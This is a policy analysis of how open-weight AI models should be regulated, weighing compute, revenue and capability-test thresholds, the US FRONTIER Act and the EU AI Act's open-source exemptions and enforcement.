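Counting only the added computing would fix that problem but create a loophole. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, add another 9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold, even though the total would be 1.8 × 10^26. SB 1047's separate, lower limit for fine-tuning was a better solution because the university would be far below it and the company far above it.

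### Revenue, computing power or tested ability?

Lawmakers have set thresholds for safety duties based on revenue, computing power and tests of ability. Revenue shows whether a developer can afford the duties. Computing power shows the scale of training, and a developer knows it before training starts. Tests of ability show most directly whether a model is dangerous, but they can be run only after the model exists.

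Computing power has been the most popular measure because it is easy to count. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave strong evidence against relying on it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still be above it.

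If the FRONTIER Act had been law this year, most new Claude models wouldn't have counted as frontier models, and Anthropic could have released them without the public reports the bill requires. Anthropic's disclosure of this is hard to see as self-serving, because it weakens the case for a threshold that would have spared the company work.

Open models can also gain dangerous capabilities with relatively little training compute. As of late October, the largest known Chinese training run had used only about 2 × 10^25 operations, yet GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building Chrome exploits.

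The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time because it lets officials raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If the computing needed to reach the same ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. The bill would cover the 2026 model but not the equally dangerous 2028 one. Officials should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

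Kaplan was responding to a different single number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Lower is better. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, thought it was much better than computing power alone, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But it misses whatever a model learns afterwards, as the figures in IT之家's report show:

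| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan prefers a combination that includes tests of the finished model and auditors who work inside the company.

Tests can miss dangerous abilities, and a startup can't plan around duties that depend on a result it won't have until training ends.

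The thresholds work best in sequence. A computing-power threshold, set much lower than the current one, could determine who has to run the tests. A threshold of 10^25 operations would include the largest Chinese models. A small or heavily distilled model might still fall below it, so the tests should also apply to any model that scores close to the best open models on ordinary benchmarks. The test results would then determine whether the developer has further duties, and its revenue would determine how much paperwork it must file and who pays for the tests.

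### The same weights from a large company and a nonprofit

An example shows how much the choice matters. A large company has earned $60 billion over three years and spent $40 billion on AI. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A nonprofit with an income of $45 million over the same period retrains an existing open model. The original training and the retraining together use 6 × 10^25 operations. Both models build working exploits for 12% of the flaws in a test, and both developers publish their weights on the same day.

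| Threshold | Large company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered |
| More than 10^26 training operations | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Every duty in all three tiers | No duties, and no emergency orders |
| Tested hacking ability | Covered | Covered |

A criminal can download either model and get the same help from it. If only the company has to test its model, the public learns about the danger from only one of the two.

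Small changes to the example give odd results. If the company had trained more efficiently and used 6 × 10^25 operations, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't have covered its model either. If the nonprofit had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would have had to publish a report and obey emergency orders, but not test anything. A startup that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would have the same duties as the nonprofit, because the large tier requires both the spending and the revenue.

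The argument for exempting the nonprofit is cost. A worst-case test with a $1 million computing budget would take 0.0025% of the company's three-year AI spending but about 7% of the nonprofit's annual income. Yearly audits and registration would add to that. Excusing the nonprofit from the audits makes sense because they mostly check how a large organisation behaves. There is much less reason to excuse the model from a safety test, which a public body such as CAISI could run and pay for.

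### The dispute of July 2026

Public argument over whether the law should require such tests began in late July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The version Microsoft hosts has more than 200 signers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

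The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and can't easily trace modified copies. It argues against prohibition on the grounds that defenders need models as good as the attackers', outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect, and relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. The signers want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

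Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never supported a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop criminals, who rarely operate as legitimate businesses. He called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

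Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, DoorDash saves money by using Kimi, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI startups. Profit doesn't explain every signature, since EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also signed. It also doesn't fully explain OpenAI's, since the company earns most of its money from closed models.

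Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's Shepard and Eastland. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, thought Anthropic's position defensible in principle but noted that it suits a well-funded developer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company's warnings about danger now also serve to impress investors. Still, Amodei opposed a ban that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge.

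Open models can help defenders, as the letter argues, and Hugging Face's investigation in July is a good example. They also help research on safeguards, because people can retrain them and see what breaks. But old copies of an open model keep a flaw after it is found, so the letter goes too far in suggesting that finding a flaw leads to a fix.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule for open models, because the first harm would occur after the weights have spread. Amodei, for example, fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. There is little public evidence of how much current models would help, and he wants to find out through tests rather than assume the answer.

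His own proposal omits what happens when a model fails, which is the most important part. If the developer can't publish a model that fails, mandatory testing restricts some open models, and its fairness depends on who sets the pass mark. Shepard and Eastland report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could end up judging the free products that undercut them if the industry's experts came mainly from closed developers. Publishing the pass mark before testing begins and having a public body run the tests would reduce that risk.

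Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. An American law could delay Ergo but not Kimi. This would put American developers at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it sounds if the law covers only models more capable than any already available to download. An American developer that had only caught up with Kimi could take a short test and publish. One that moved well ahead would wait longer, but during the wait it would have no open Chinese rival at that level to lose customers to.

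## What does the EU AI Act exempt, and would a similar exemption suit the United States?

The EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The White House's testing framework excuses open models from testing however capable they are. The European structure would suit the United States better, with changes. The EU identifies systemic-risk models mainly by the computing power used to train them, which can miss dangerous models, and some of the duties it places on their developers make little sense for weights that anyone can download.

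### What the text exempts

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build it into their products.

Article 2(12) deals with systems. It takes those released under free and open-source licences out of the Act, with three exceptions listed in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*:

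- high-risk systems, such as the program that ranks job applicants;
- systems that do something Article 5 bans;
- systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots, which must tell people they are machines.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exemption surprisingly limited. The exemption mostly helps low-risk software, which would have been subject to few requirements under the Act anyway.

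The models that American policymakers argue about usually fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of qualifying open-source models from three duties. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
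|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

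The reasoning is that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights don't show what data a model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those two points remain.

The Act also applies to providers outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market there, and the developer is responsible rather than the site. An American developer can avoid this responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider.

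### Where the exemption ends

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching that threshold would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17 million at $2.50 an hour. A developer that can spend this much on training can usually afford serious tests too.

The Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

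The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove the classification. This rule is sensible for open models because users can often remove safeguards after release.

An open licence doesn't exempt the developer of a model that presents systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in part in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, the model's transparency isn't a sufficient reason to excuse such a developer.

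### Which licences qualify, and what counts as charging

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify it:

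- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on redistribution;
- extra licences for products with more than a set number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Developers can require credit, or require people to share modified versions on similar terms. They can also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups.

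The safety exception makes the Commission's test looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, and the Act doesn't require developers to publish training code or a full account of the data. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss therefore qualifies in Europe, although the model doesn't meet the Initiative's definition.

A developer may verify users before they download the model, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Vetted access could therefore fit within the exemption, but a rule against foreign users, like the one the US government imposed on Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, probably wouldn't.

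The developer also can't charge for the model. Under the guidelines, charging includes requiring a support contract or offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. It also includes collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it. The developer can still sell optional support, extra tools and premium versions. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company, don't count as charging.

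Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including what it can and can't do.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24.

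If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model.

A new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission.

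This protects most people who fine-tune. A hospital that adapts a model to its records will use a tiny fraction of the original computing, and so will someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risk. That implies the developer should plan for small, predictable modifications, including the removal of refusals.

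The weakness of the one-third rule is that a fairly small amount of training can greatly increase a dangerous ability. If another company had produced GLM-5.3's hacking gains from GLM-5.2 with a fifth of the original training compute, the rule wouldn't have made that company the provider. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it could still look at the actual change, but a modifier can't be sure in advance whether it will count as the provider.

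### Four examples

Ai2's Olmicro, a fully open research model, is probably too small to fall under the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Olmicro's largest training run used 128 chips for about a week, which is about 3 × 10^22 operations at the chip speed assumed above.

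An Ai2 model trained with ten times as much compute would cross that threshold. With a qualifying licence, Ai2 would need only the copyright policy and the data summary, and it already publishes its data.

Full openness doesn't qualify a model for the exemption if it is above the systemic-risk line of 10^25 training operations, though. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model that used 375 billion parameters for every token, as many as the largest K2 Horizon model has, would therefore reach the line after about 4.4 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they could train on more text before reaching it.

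Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires larger businesses to get a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Under the Commission's interpretation, that restriction disqualifies the licence from the exemption, so Meta must provide the full documentation even if the model poses no systemic risk. Amazon's Ergo is harder to classify because its free licence comes with an acceptable use policy. The licence could qualify if the policy bans only dangerous uses in narrow, objective terms, but not if it broadly bans any use Amazon objects to.

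Suppose a startup lets universities use its model for free but charges companies €10,000 a year. It gets no exemption because it charges for commercial use. If it instead publishes the same weights under Apache 2.0 and sells optional hosting and support, it qualifies. Reflection could qualify the same way with Beam if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model with 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the largest known Chinese training run as of late October 2026, and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. Every duty in the table applies. The developer must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, but it doesn't need permission to publish. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress would impose no duties on the same model, because its threshold is 10^26 operations.

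### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act on 27 July 2026, mainly to delay duties that weren't ready. The rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Steptoe notes that the amendments didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. They also left Article 2(12) and the open-source exemption for those models unchanged.

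The change that matters most for open developers is a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It is in Article 5, so the open-source exemption does not cover it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the release of a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also bans the release of a system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the developer hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

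A filter on an open image generator probably isn't adequate if users can switch it off by deleting one line of code. Removing sexual images and pictures of children from the training data should count for more, because a user would have to retrain the model to undo it. The preamble also says that corrective steps after misuse should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A developer can therefore publish a safer version without having to recall copies it can't reach.

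This suits image generators better than a computing threshold does, because many of them are small. But it can't remove the old ones already on people's computers. It also applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only weights, with no program to run them, might argue that it hasn't released one.

From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems must have a written agreement with their component suppliers covering the information and help the makers need to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus kept that distinction and added fines for breaking the rule. If a company builds a hiring tool on downloaded weights, it may need an agreement with a developer it has never spoken to. A standard agreement published with the model might solve this, but the Commission should confirm that this would meet the requirement.

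### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The duties of these models' providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Office's enforcement powers followed a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Fines can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open model, a withdrawal order would affect only the official download page and the developer's own service.

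The Omnibus gave the office further powers over AI systems when the company that makes the system, or another company in its group, also makes the model. The office can inspect company premises and charge daily penalties. For example, it would supervise an assistant that Meta built on Muse Spark. If an unrelated retailer built a shopping assistant on Muse Spark Open, national authorities would normally supervise it.

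Companies that build on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). This could help a small company that needs information from a large developer. It is less useful when the model is open and qualifies for the exemption, because its developer doesn't owe that information.

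The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks, and also asked them how they comply with copyright law.

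Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hadn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but sets no number. Enforcement could also become part of a trade dispute, since President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies.

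### How American and Chinese developers have responded

Most large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

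A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code. If it signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code, and may reduce its fines if it keeps its commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods of meeting those duties and can expect more questions. An open developer below the systemic-risk threshold needs only the copyright chapter and the data summary, though it can volunteer for the safety commitments.

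The training-data summaries are the best public evidence of what companies have done. The Irish research group AIAL searches for and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported finding 39. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary that AIAL could find. AIAL's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80, including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

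The increase suggests that enforcement worked to some extent, although AIAL may also have become better at finding summaries. The summaries are often hard to find, and AIAL considers most of them too vague to be useful. Most companies say they used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, but not which version.

| Developer and model | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
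| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling Small | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | No summary found | No summary found |
| IBM, Granite 4.2 | No summary found | No summary found |

These are one group's judgements, but they suggest that cost is a weak excuse for a poor summary, since some of the best came from organisations far smaller than OpenAI or Meta. Publishing weights also doesn't make a company open about its data, which supports the decision to keep the summary duty for open models.

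Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, three of the most important open developers, appear in none of AIAL's lists of found or missing summaries, so it is unclear whether they have complied. Even a good summary of training data would not show whether they had tested their models for hacking.

### Do the rules reward false claims of openness?

Critics of open-washing can object that the Act extends its open-source exemption to developers who keep their data and training code secret. For example, OpenAI can qualify for the exemption for gpt-oss without publishing enough for a researcher to reproduce the model.

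The EU AI Act gives qualifying open-source developers only a little relief. It excuses them from three administrative duties, but they must still describe their training data. The Commission also doesn't accept licences with commercial limits like Meta's and Moonshot's, so its definition of open source is stricter than the one many companies use.

The reply would be stronger if the summaries were better. Open Future, which campaigns for more disclosure, suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that companies were holding back their summaries before enforcement began and waiting to see what others would publish. Grades of C and D a year after the duty began suggest that many companies still do as little as they can. The AI Office could fix much of this by requiring specific facts, such as which version of Common Crawl a company used and which websites it copied most.

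The exemption also seems too small to change how large companies release models. Meta published Muse Spark Open and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a year after the guidelines appeared, and both companies kept commercial limits that don't qualify under the guidelines. The paperwork a company would avoid is worth little compared with the income those limits protect. A developer whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold gains nothing under the Act from a freer licence.

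### Does the law look at the licence instead of the danger?

Suppose two developers publish equally capable models below the systemic-risk threshold, one under Apache 2.0 and the other under a research-only licence. The second developer has to write more documentation, even though a criminal would ignore the licence and could misuse either model.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a model's licence mainly affects how much its developer must document, and the extra documentation mostly helps regulators and companies that build products. The serious safety duties, including testing for severe risks, apply whatever the licence to any model above the systemic-risk threshold, which is based mainly on computing power.

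The computing-power threshold is the weaker part. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matches some far larger models. By the usual estimate, a model of its size, 27 billion parameters, would need about 62 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 operations. Extended training on tasks afterward would add to the total, but a small model can plausibly be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

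The Commission can designate such a model, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't let American officials do. But a developer's systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission notifies the developer, and by then the weights may be public. To act before then, the AI Office would have to test promising models while developers still offered them only through a hosted service. Z.ai's two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 would have left a small team little time to do this.

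### Can an open developer meet the duties above the line?

As with the FRONTIER Act, the difficulties begin after a model's weights are published. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, and the AI Office asked companies in its August requests how they monitor use, but a developer that publishes its weights controls only its own service. The Commission also treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but this makes sense only while the weights are secret.

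The Commission has responded that it will enforce the rules in a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" way. That may work in practice, but it leaves an open developer dependent on officials' judgement. The Omnibus has a better solution, a clause that adjusts corrective steps to how a developer released its system. The guidelines should take the same approach to systemic risk by requiring a developer, after publication, to control its own service, warn others about problems and take account of what it learns before the next release.

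This wouldn't excuse a poor decision to publish. If tests showed that a retrained copy could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer's main way to reduce the risk would be to keep the weights private.

### How the White House exemption differs

The two exemptions help different developers. The EU's applies only to models below the systemic-risk threshold, while the American one matters only near the frontier, because the White House framework covers only state-of-the-art models.

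| | EU AI Act | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Which open models benefit | Those with a free licence and no charge for the model | Open models generally, as reported |
| What they avoid | Documentation and an EU representative | Government testing before release |
| Upper limit | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | None reported |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer models in the EU | Chinese models left out |
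| Text | Public | Unpublished |

The American version is harder to rely on because it is secret. Companies outside the process have to guess at its contents, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. A European developer, by contrast, can read the guidelines and see that it will lose the exemption if it sets a limit on monthly users.

Neither exemption does much at home for small American developers. A university with a modest model has nothing to submit to the White House, and no general federal law requires the kind of documentation that the European exemption waives. Copying that exemption alone would therefore change almost nothing. It would start to matter if Congress adopted a computing threshold as low as 10^25 operations, because more developers would then have to run tests, and those whose open models proved safe would need relief from the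 remaining paperwork.

Congress couldn't copy the EU's copyright duty directly, because that duty depends on an opt-out in European law. It could more easily require a short training-data summary, and the best European summaries show that small developers can write one. The requirement would help researchers and rights holders more than it would prevent attacks.

The White House design gives large companies an advantage that the EU exemption does not. If Amazon built an open model with leading hacking abilities, it could skip a review that OpenAI would be expected to accept for an equally capable closed model. That gives companies a slight reason to publish weights instead of selling access when publication adds the most risk.

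Large American companies that offer models with systemic risk in Europe already have to evaluate them, so matching the EU's safety duties would also cost these companies little if American law accepted the same tests. If it required different ones, companies would have to pay for both sets, with little added benefit to the public.

For public safety, the European design is better in principle because it still requires testing for the models whose release is irreversible. How much it improves safety depends on the quality of the tests. Developers mostly evaluate their own models, and the AI Office has few people to check their work. The White House framework would have the advantage of government testers, but only for closed models.

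Europe's experience also suggests that rules can affect Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance published data summaries under a European law, probably because they wanted to keep doing business in Europe. A US safety test that might block a release would be much more demanding, so Moonshot might refuse to take it or exclude the United States from its licence. Companies and individuals could still download the weights elsewhere. The United States could expect some cooperation from Chinese companies that want American customers, but it could not expect to control what they publish.

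### What an American version should keep and change

Congress should keep the European principle that an open licence can reduce paperwork but can't excuse a dangerous model from testing. Combined with a low computing threshold and tests for dangerous abilities, it could work like this:

- If an open model stays below the limits in those tests, its developer is excused from routine reports when it publishes the weights, instructions and a useful account of the training data.
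- If a model exceeds a limit, the full safety duties apply whatever its licence, except that duties after publication cover only things the developer controls.

The tests shouldn't depend on the licence, because K3.1 Pro's commercial limits don't make it safer than a model under Apache 2.0. Relief from paperwork can still vary with the licence, because that relief rewards developers for giving the public something. Congress could offer more relief to a developer like Ai2, which publishes its data and code, than to one that publishes only weights.

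Congress could borrow the one-third rule for people who modify models, with an exception. Anyone who deliberately trains a model to improve its hacking or weapons-related abilities should have to test the result before publishing it, even if the training used much less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The university that adapts a model to a minority language would stay exempt, but a company that turned GLM-5.2 into something like GLM-5.3 would have to test it before release.

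Testing would probably delay American developers more than Chinese ones, but Congress could limit the delay by setting a deadline for government testers and letting the developer publish if the testers miss it. Thirty days, the longest period in the White House framework, would be a reasonable starting point. That deadline would leave less time for difficult biology tests, so the developer should have to begin those during training.
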